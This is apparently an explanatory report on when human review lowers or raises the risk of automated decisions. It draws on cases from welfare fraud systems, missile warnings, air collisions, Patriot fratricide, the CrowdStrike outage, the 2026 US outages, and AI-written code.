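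But Michigan's figures cast doubt on the idea that there were too many fraud cases for staff to check. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases in about 22 months, or roughly 2,400 a month. In the first four months of 2017, reviewers checked 14,454, or about 3,600 a month, although reviewing an old case may be quicker than investigating a new one, and the agency may have brought in extra staff.

The expected savings also depended on the findings being right, though wrong accusations could look like savings while they were bringing in money. Robodebt was supposed to recover A$2.3 billion but made no financial gain, according to the University of Queensland. In Michigan, a fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

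An agency can keep many of the advantages of automation by having a computer search for mismatches and staff decide whether to accuse anyone. Australia did this before Robodebt, and Michigan has required trained staff to decide every fraud case since August 2015. Michigan's staff contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. Human review costs more than a fully automatic system, but staff examine only the cases that the computer flags.

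### Disability support budgets

The Australian government now plans to automate a much larger decision, which is how much funding disabled people receive for support through the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). A program would calculate a person's support budget from an assessment of their needs, and staff would not be able to override the result.

Parliament passed new NDIS laws in 2026. The scheme's website presents them under the heading "Securing the NDIS for future generations" (NDIS, 2026), which frames the government's case as keeping the scheme affordable in the long run. Another argument is that a fixed formula would be fairer, because it would give the same budget to everyone with the same assessment. If planners can adjust budgets as they see fit, people with similar needs may receive different amounts, and those who argue most effectively may get the most.

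People with the same assessment may still need different amounts of help, which weakens this argument. Suppose two people both need someone with them at night, but one lives with a relative who can do this and the other lives alone. If the assessment does not record that difference, the formula cannot allow for it. A planner who noticed could not correct the budget, and everyone who needs this help and lives alone would receive too little until somebody changed the assessment or the formula.

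Weisenberger (2026) reports in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* that in September 2026 the program was still awaiting validation and approval by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's regulator of medicines and medical devices. In an earlier article, *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* (2026), Weisenberger argued that removing people from the process would damage lives. The government could test that claim before the program sets any budgets by having experienced planners independently assess the same people as the program, then examining the cases where the results differ most.

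## When a human decision-maker lowers the risk and when it raises it

A planner who could override the NDIS program would correct some of its mistakes but would also spoil some budgets that were right. A simple model can compare the two effects. Suppose a system makes a wrong decision with probability q. A reviewer catches a wrong decision with probability c and overturns a right one with probability f. The final decision is wrong if the reviewer misses a mistake or adds one, so the error rate with review is

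q(1 − c) + (1 − q)f

Without review, the error rate is q, so review reduces errors only if qc is greater than (1 − q)f. The table shows the results for a reviewer who catches half of all wrong decisions and overturns 1 per cent of right ones.

| System's error rate | Errors per 10,000 cases without review | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
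| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 1,080 |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 95 | 345 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 100 | 105 |

This reviewer cuts the error rate of a poor system from 20 to 10.8 per cent, but raises that of a good one from 1 to about 1.5 per cent. The break-even point is a system error rate of just under 2 per cent. In practice, reviewers also tend to catch a smaller share of errors (c) as a system improves, because, as the monitoring experiments found, people with other work to do stop checking a machine that behaves consistently.

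The table counts all mistakes as equally serious, but they rarely are. With a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the reviewer adds about two errors for each one they correct. Review is still worthwhile if the system's errors do more than twice as much harm as the reviewer's.

Delay has opposite effects depending on whether the reviewer is in or on the loop. Suppose a missile will arrive in 10 seconds and the reviewer takes 15 to decide. With the reviewer in the loop, the defence needs approval and never fires in time, which is as bad as overturning every right decision to fire. With the reviewer on the loop, the defence fires unless vetoed, and the veto always comes too late to stop a wrong decision to fire.

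Reviewers also catch less when they share the system's mistake, as Michigan's investigators did when they averaged wages. If a reviewer shares the assumption behind 70 per cent of the mistakes and catches 80 per cent of the rest, c is only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system. They describe a hospital doctor who oversees an early-warning program and has gradually adopted its way of recognising danger. The doctor can still overrule an alert, but no longer has a fully independent view of which patients are at risk.

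### False missile warnings in the United States

Reviewers are much more likely to catch a mistake when they have evidence that did not pass through the faulty part of the system. The US missile-warning network provided such evidence. Satellites detected the heat of a launch, and ground radars later detected the missile itself. Computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, processed the data and sent warnings to other command posts, including the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. Those two posts also received data directly from the satellites and one type of radar, bypassing NORAD's computers.

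On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, because simulated data from a test had entered the live system. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. According to Brown, officers noticed within about a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no attack, and they judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

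NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million.

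The next alarms came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and soon afterwards it showed 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

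The chip failure was a hardware fault, but it produced a warning of war because of the message format. If the test message had had no field for the number of missiles, the same fault would probably have produced nonsense. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) also cites the lack of adequate software checks for outgoing messages as a cause.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, explain why officers disbelieved the screens within minutes:

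- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
- Different command posts were seeing very different numbers.

NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed nothing wrong. This helped when Strategic Air Command telephoned to check, but it also meant that NORAD could not see the false warnings it was sending.

Engineers added an automatic check to stop the error from recurring. On 6 June they ran the system in the same configuration to look for the cause. The 2s came back, the new check failed to stop them, and the bomber crews started their engines again. In another memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown said these failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He relied on people to prevent anything irreversible.

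NORAD then changed the test message, added more automatic checks and installed a screen that showed what it was sending. It also required its commander to release every outgoing warning. Strategic Air Command had previously told its duty officers to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Under most conditions, they now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

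Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow received a satellite report that the United States had launched a missile. Reports of four more followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to judge whether the warning was genuine.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had given the satellite a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the base and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected sunlight towards the sensors, and light from high clouds passed through little air, so less of it was absorbed. If this explanation is right, the system had a specification error, because its rules did not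 account for such reflections.

Petrov checked the readings from other satellites, and they agreed with the warning, according to a case study by Chatham House, a British research institute. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious. He had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and he did not think that rating was technically possible in the conditions. No radar or telescope confirmed the launches, and he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the warning was real at 50/50.

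Some of his evidence was weaker than it seems. Soviet radars could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes later than the satellites could, so the lack of radar detections meant little at first. The small number of missiles was evidence against an all-out attack, but not against an accidental launch. His reasoning worked because he knew something about American strategy that the program did not account for, but the same reasoning could have misled him in a different situation.

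The Soviet system also had safeguards besides Petrov. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Podvig says that the alert automatically went to higher command centres and that Petrov could neither order a strike nor stop one. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders would have fired only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A wrong report from Petrov would have been dangerous, especially at such a tense time, but it probably would not have started a war by itself.

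### What the caught alarms can prove

People judged all these warnings correctly, but that is little evidence of how they would treat a real attack. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms reached the next level, and none reached the final level, which would have involved the president. Because no attack took place, an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would also have been right every time. In the model, these cases provide some evidence about c but none about f.

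An officer can also dismiss a true warning. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, US radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft. The officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due that day and told the operators not to worry. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews could have handled a real attack if stray data had confused them first.

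The evidence about c is also biased, because if people had believed a false warning and started a nuclear war, there would probably have been no investigation. Even an unbiased sample this small would prove little. Six false alarms are known from these years, counting a radar error involving an old rocket in October 1979 and a six-second alarm in May 1980. People who missed 39 per cent of false alarms would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching six in a row.

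Some officials came close to acting on a false alarm. In an account by Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive, William Odom phoned his boss Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, one night to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

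In other circumstances, officers might not have had enough time to identify a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of a missile from a submarine off Oregon. Odom said it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Officers needed nearly six minutes to settle the alarm of November 1979. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that they might also have reacted more strongly during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. According to the National Security Archive, Odom argued in 1979 against launching missiles on electronic warning alone because he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough".

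### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew believed the airliner was a fighter descending to attack, although it was climbing in a civilian air corridor. The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar data and displayed each aircraft's position and movement, had tracked the airliner correctly. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports the official finding that the crew misinterpreted the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing.

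Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how a reused track number added to the confusion. Vincennes had labelled the airliner as track 4474, and a nearby ship, USS Sides, had labelled it 4131. The computer matched the two tracks and kept the number from Sides. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain of Vincennes asked about 4474, his crew replied that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner was climbing at about 360 knots.

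The computer had matched the tracks correctly, and the crew's answer to the question was also correct. The danger came from reassigning a track number while the captain was still using it for another aircraft. Checking the figures for track 4474 more carefully would have helped only if somebody had also checked which aircraft they described.

The captain of Sides, David Carlson, judged the aircraft to be an airliner because his own ship's radar showed it climbing steadily and he detected no signals typical of an F-14 fighter. But he assumed that Vincennes had a better picture from its more advanced radar and did not pass on his view.

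Soviet forces had similarly confused two aircraft on 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm. According to Chatham House, they were tracking an American reconnaissance plane when its path crossed that of a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747. They lost the reconnaissance plane and began following the airliner instead. A Soviet fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the airliner, but this did not alarm the controllers on the ground, and he shot it down on their orders. All 269 people on board died.

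### The collision at Überlingen, 2002

A human decision can also interfere with an automatic system that is working well. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to the German accident investigators' final report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). Both aircraft had TCAS, a fixed-rule system that detects nearby aircraft and, to avoid a collision, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

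A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued a command to climb to the Tupolev and a command to descend to the Boeing. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. In the cockpit record in *View of the events (last minute)*, an appendix to the investigation, one of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the TCAS command was "climb", and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS issued the Tupolev's crew a command to climb faster.

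Ignoring TCAS was especially dangerous because each aircraft's instruction relied on the other crew obeying theirs. The controller could not see the instructions TCAS had given either crew. The Tupolev's crew might reasonably have thought that he had more information about the traffic than TCAS did, and the rules did not make clear which of the two to obey. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found the international rules on TCAS ambiguous, so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

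International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it. TCAS also had a weakness, because it kept instructing the Boeing to descend although the Tupolev was descending too. Designers later changed the program so that it reverses its instructions more readily when one aircraft does not comply.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

TCAS still depends on pilots to carry out its instructions, but a pilot who has passed out cannot respond to any warning. Some fighter pilots lose consciousness in tight turns, and others fly into the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has said that such crashes caused three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

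The US Air Force began using an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up, then returns control to the pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but the system pulled the aircraft up before the student could. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

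Here the program checks the pilot, so the roles in the model are reversed. Pilots almost always fly safely, so q is tiny and even rare needless interventions could outnumber the rescues. If a pilot needed rescuing once in 50,000 low-level manoeuvres and the program intervened needlessly once in 10,000, there would be about five needless interventions for every rescue, and pilots might switch the system off. The designers therefore made the program wait until the last moment at which it could still prevent a crash. They also let pilots override it.

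The record of saves is stronger evidence than most counts of prevented accidents, because flight data can show that an aircraft was heading for the ground and that the pilot was not responding. But the record leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it does not give a success rate.

### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries with human operators shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. According to a British military inquiry published in 2004, the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification transmitter had probably failed.

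The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. They also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of air traffic. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if a missile had been heading for their radar.

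On 2 April, the US Patriot air-defence system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready in case they were needed. But the battery was in automatic mode, so its launchers fired once they were ready, without a separate order to fire.

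The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so the batteries observed friendly aircraft far more often than Iraqi missiles, and even a very low rate of misidentification could cause deaths. Patriot intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles, which gave crews a good reason to rely on it for that task. But approving a shot at an aircraft required a different check, which the operators had too little time, training and outside information to do well.

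### One error across a whole force

Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the danger of removing people depends on how much damage a system can do before somebody stops it, as well as on how often it fails. A person who approves each shot can notice that the last one hit the wrong target and refuse the next. Without that person, a faulty weapon may keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons with the same software may fail at the same time, which is known as a common-cause failure.

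Suppose 1,000 crews each fire by mistake on one day in 100, independently of one another. There are about ten mistaken shots a day. Now suppose one program controls all 1,000 weapons, and an error makes them all fire by mistake on the same one day in 100. The average is still ten a day, so the formula for the error rate gives the same result. But all 1,000 mistaken shots come at once, which could start a war.

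People can share mistakes too. The Patriot crews had similar training and used the same software, and the second fatal shooting came ten days after the first. But the gap gave commanders a chance to investigate and change procedures, which they would not have had if every battery had fired within the same minute.

The main reply to Scharre is that some defences must fire faster than a person can approve each shot. An anti-ship missile that flies at 800 metres per second and appears 20 kilometres away will arrive in 25 seconds. If an operator needs ten seconds to assess each incoming missile, they can approve only two shots before the first missiles of a large salvo hit. Scharre accepts the use of automatic defences in such situations, and many countries already use them on ships and around bases.

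This reply is strongest for a ship under missile attack. It is weaker for a weapon that searches a large area for targets, because waiting another minute may do little harm and the weapon may encounter many things its programmers did not expect. Even on a ship, a person can decide when to switch on the automatic mode and what it may fire at. That person has much less information than someone judging a particular target, but has more time to decide.

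### US policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so it covers fixed-rule weapons as well as those that use AI.

The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive exempts from this review supervised systems that defend ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

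The policy is stricter for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using them. In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring deliberate human action to carry out those decisions.

Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them. Meanwhile, the military is preparing to give these weapons a larger role. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).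 Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating a command does not by itself change how much human judgement the directive requires.

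## Fewer people writing, checking and updating the code

The officers at NORAD and the investigators in Michigan checked what a system had already produced. People also oversee a fixed-rule system before it runs, when they write its rules, review and test each change, and decide when to release it. They keep doing this work as long as the system is in use, and every change can add an error. The check that would have kept NATS's flight-plan program running was lost in a rewrite, and the Patriot's clock became dangerous when programmers tried to improve it.

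Suppose a company releases 100 changes a month, and one change in 1,000 causes a serious failure. It can expect a serious failure about every ten months. If it starts releasing 1,000 changes a month and takes the same care over each, it can expect one every month. If rushing also doubles the risk of each change, it can expect two a month.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

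The computers were running CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a program that watches for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel and loads early in start-up to catch malicious software that also starts early. An error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the program after long testing, and between versions it sends out small files of detection rules so that customers are protected against new kinds of attack. The sensor also contains AI models, but the rules in these files are separate from them. They are text patterns written by CrowdStrike's engineers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one such file caused the crashes:

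1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule, for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. A definitions file listed 21 fields, or pieces of information, that a rule of this type could examine. The sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. For five months, every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look at the missing value.
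3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field.
4. An automatic checker compared the new rules with the definitions file, which allowed 21 fields, and passed them.
5. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on one of these channels, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. The code did not check where the list ended, so it treated whatever came next in memory as an address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

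The mismatch came from a coding error in the sensor, which supplied 20 fields when the definition called for 21. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes it as a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21, which makes the update look at fault. But the update matched the definition, and CrowdStrike later corrected the sensor to supply all 21 fields. The error had no effect until a rule used the last field.

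CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule, but the tests could not reveal the error. In all 12 automated test cases, the engineers who chose the data had put a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate stress test used a rule designed to match any value. After these tests, CrowdStrike relied on the checker for each new rule, without trying the rule on a working sensor.

The checker could not have caught this error because it used the same definitions file as the tool engineers wrote the rules with, and that file described the sensor incorrectly. Running the new file on a single test computer would probably have exposed the problem within minutes.

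CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and customers had little control over when they received them. The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. The file had disabled an average of more than 100,000 computers for each minute it was available.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it, because most of them crashed again before they could download a replacement. Technicians had to start each one in recovery mode and delete the file, often in person and often after typing a long key to unlock the disk. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8 million computers would take 2 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people. The work probably took less time than that, since some computers recovered after repeated restarts and Microsoft released a tool that automated part of the job. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99 per cent of sensors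 were back online.

CrowdStrike lists six weaknesses in its process, and correcting any one of them beforehand would have prevented or reduced the crashes. One was the lack of a check comparing the number of fields in the definition with the number in the code. Engineers wrote that check on the day of the failure and had it in use eight days later, so difficulty can't be the reason they hadn't written it earlier.

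CrowdStrike stresses in its report that the file was configuration data, not code. This distinction may explain why the company tested these files less thoroughly than new versions of the sensor, but a changed setting can trigger a latent error just as a changed program can.

### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email outage on 12 November 2026 was the first of several large failures in the United States within about a week. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide the next day. United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency also had failures, and some cash machines stopped working. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no proof that the failures were connected and no sign of a cyberattack, according to eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026).

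Some officials blamed the outages on the rush to repair security flaws. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that AI models had found thousands of vulnerabilities (errors that an attacker can exploit) in the preceding months. Leaving a known vulnerability in place risks an attack, so organisations have less time to test repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the authorities believed the outages had occurred because companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described "enormous pressure" to patch vulnerabilities immediately, "often all at once". He thought the evidence so far suggested that legitimate efforts to secure systems were responsible, but he added that investigators still needed to establish what had happened.

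DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former officials with experience of security work also said hurried repairs can make downtime more likely. This does not establish that hurried repairs caused these particular outages.

| Failure | What is known | Was it a software error? | Was urgent patching involved? |
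|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email | A latent error in a July update met unusually heavy load | Yes | Not established |
| FAA network | A flood of messages began during an equipment upgrade | Partly, on the findings so far | Probably not |
| United Airlines | Several applications for pilots failed for 30 minutes | Not established | Not established |
| NSA classified network | Officials said it was not a cyberattack | Not established | Not established |
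| Apple | The company blamed a technical issue | Not established | Not established |

Microsoft's outage started with a repair, but the faulty update had been in use for months, so haste is a poor explanation. Microsoft says the error was specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online and absent from the standard version of Windows, so it would have been harder to find by testing Windows itself. Planned maintenance had reduced the gateway's capacity that day and might have included security patches. If so, patching contributed to the outage, but only as one of three conditions that the gateway should have been able to handle.

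### The FAA's router

The FAA's failure began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a new network device. The agency is replacing copper telephone lines with fibre, and 20-year-old routers, which direct network traffic, with modern equipment. On the afternoon of 13 November, the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds.

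This flood may have overwhelmed older equipment, according to the FAA's first account, which Scribner (2026) summarises in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*. The flood disrupted radio and radar feeds, reportedly at more than half of the 22 centres that mainly handle high-altitude traffic. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. By the FAA's count, airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas.

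The organisations involved have described the cause differently:

- FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the new router could not configure itself properly because of a fault in the main fibre line, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). He also spoke of a "design flaw" that nobody had noticed until three elements combined.
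- L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre. It has asked the router's manufacturer to modify the software.
- HPE, which made the new device, denies that it is a router at all. It told Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, that the device had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it, and that the request for new software had gone to another manufacturer.

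These accounts may all be partly right. A router is a fixed-rule system, and a wrong setting counts as a programming error. The request for a software change suggests that some program in the network handled the situation badly. But the broken fibre line was a physical fault, and the investigators have not publicly identified a coding error.

Whatever the final finding, the work in El Dorado was a planned replacement of old equipment, not an urgent security repair. The government pointed out that 68 similar devices had caused no trouble, but by the formula for clean tests, that record rules out only failure rates above about one in 15, at 99 per cent confidence. It was too short to show that the next installation would be safe, especially if the failure depended on a faulty line that the other sites did not have.

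People could also have limited the failure by watching the network more closely during the change. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had not monitored it adequately and that the FAA needed to improve its own monitoring, according to Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) reports that he wants his department to supervise its contractors more closely. The FAA has paused further installations and switched off the function involved on more than 60 other devices.

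### Other explanations for the outages

Steven Jackson, a professor of information science at Cornell University, told eNCA that the United States spends too little on maintaining its infrastructure, and that systems constantly running at full capacity leave little room for orderly upgrades. The FAA's failure fits this explanation well. Researchers at Forrester, a market research firm, point to the small number of companies that provide cloud computing. Having so few providers helps explain why Microsoft's error affected so many people, but not why the error occurred.

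Kalle Lyytinen, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, says that companies are cutting the staff who maintain their systems and replacing some of those workers with AI. In the model of losses at machine speed, these cuts would mostly increase the time it takes to understand a failure. NATS's supplier found the fault quickly once NATS called because its engineers knew the code. Lyytinen was giving an expert opinion about companies in general, and nobody has tied staff cuts to any of the November failures.

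None of these conditions arose in November, so they do not explain why several systems failed in one week. The patching theory is attractive because the number of newly found vulnerabilities had risen sharply in the months before. But the timing may also have been partly a coincidence. Large systems fail regularly, and journalists were looking for more failures after the first two. United's failure lasted half an hour and affected fewer than 150 flights, so it might have attracted little national attention in another month.

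Companies could test the patching theory with their own records. If the theory is right, they should have released many more urgent patches in 2026 than in earlier years, and those patches should account for a growing share of their outages.

### Code written by AI

A program written by AI is still a fixed-rule system if its instructions stay the same during use. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the code in some of its projects. AI's share of new code at leading technology firms has grown considerably since then. Lyytinen worries that AI writes code without understanding how the whole system fits together, and that fewer and fewer people understand what the code does.

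Some evidence for the first worry comes from a 2025 study by Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, which compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. The projects with Cursor produced code much faster for a short time, but had lasting increases in code complexity and in warnings from automatic checking tools. Because a warning is not necessarily an error, the study is better evidence of a higher risk of defects than of an actual increase in defects.

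In 2026 the research organisation METR asked maintainers of open-source software to review AI-written changes that had passed a standard set of automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, for reasons that included poor quality as well as outright faults. The AI tools could not revise their work after criticism, as human programmers normally can, and they dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Even so, the result suggests that an organisation that replaced its reviewers with tests would risk accepting changes that reviewers would have rejected.

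Google's DORA programme surveys software teams every year about how often they release changes and how often those changes fail. In 2024, teams that used AI more reported slightly slower and less stable releases. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, teams that used AI more reported faster releases, but still less stable ones. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The survey cannot show that AI caused the failures, because the teams that adopted it most eagerly may also have taken more risks.

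Even if AI makes fewer mistakes per change than people do, more mistakes may reach users. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week, ten contain a serious error, and reviewers catch eight of those, so two get through. With AI, the team produces 300 changes a week, of which 15, or 5 per cent, contain a serious error. The same reviewers now have a third of the time for each change. If they catch 60 per cent of the errors instead of 80, six get through. To get back to two, they would have to catch 87 per cent, or the team would have to release fewer changes.

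AI can also review code and is not affected by fatigue, but its review may not be independent. If an AI misreads the specification and then writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass every test. Similarly, CrowdStrike's checker approved a rule because the checker used the same wrong definition as the people who wrote the rule. A different model, or a person working directly from the specification, is less likely to repeat the mistake, although Ron and colleagues found that programs written with different AI tools often failed on the same inputs.

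### Errors that AI finds

AI also removes errors, including some that people had overlooked for decades. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automatic testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times, but never under the conditions that made it fail.

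Anthropic has a commercial interest in such announcements, but this kind of result is easier to check than a claim about the quality of AI-written code, because anyone with the program can run the input that is supposed to make it fail.

In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automatic systems built by seven teams searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. AI models have improved a great deal since then.

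Finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. When Anthropic announced its results in April, more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities its model had found were still unpatched. Maintainers have to confirm each flaw, write or check a repair, and make sure it breaks nothing else. Their users then have to install it. AI can do part of this work, but an organisation that lets it write and release repairs unchecked would remove people from the step where CrowdStrike's process failed.

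Suppose programmers repair 1,000 latent errors, and one repair in 20 introduces a new error. The program ends up with 950 fewer errors, but it could still fail more often. Many of the old errors, like the very rare ones that Littlewood and Strigini describe, might never have caused a failure by accident, whereas a new error could cause one on the first busy day.

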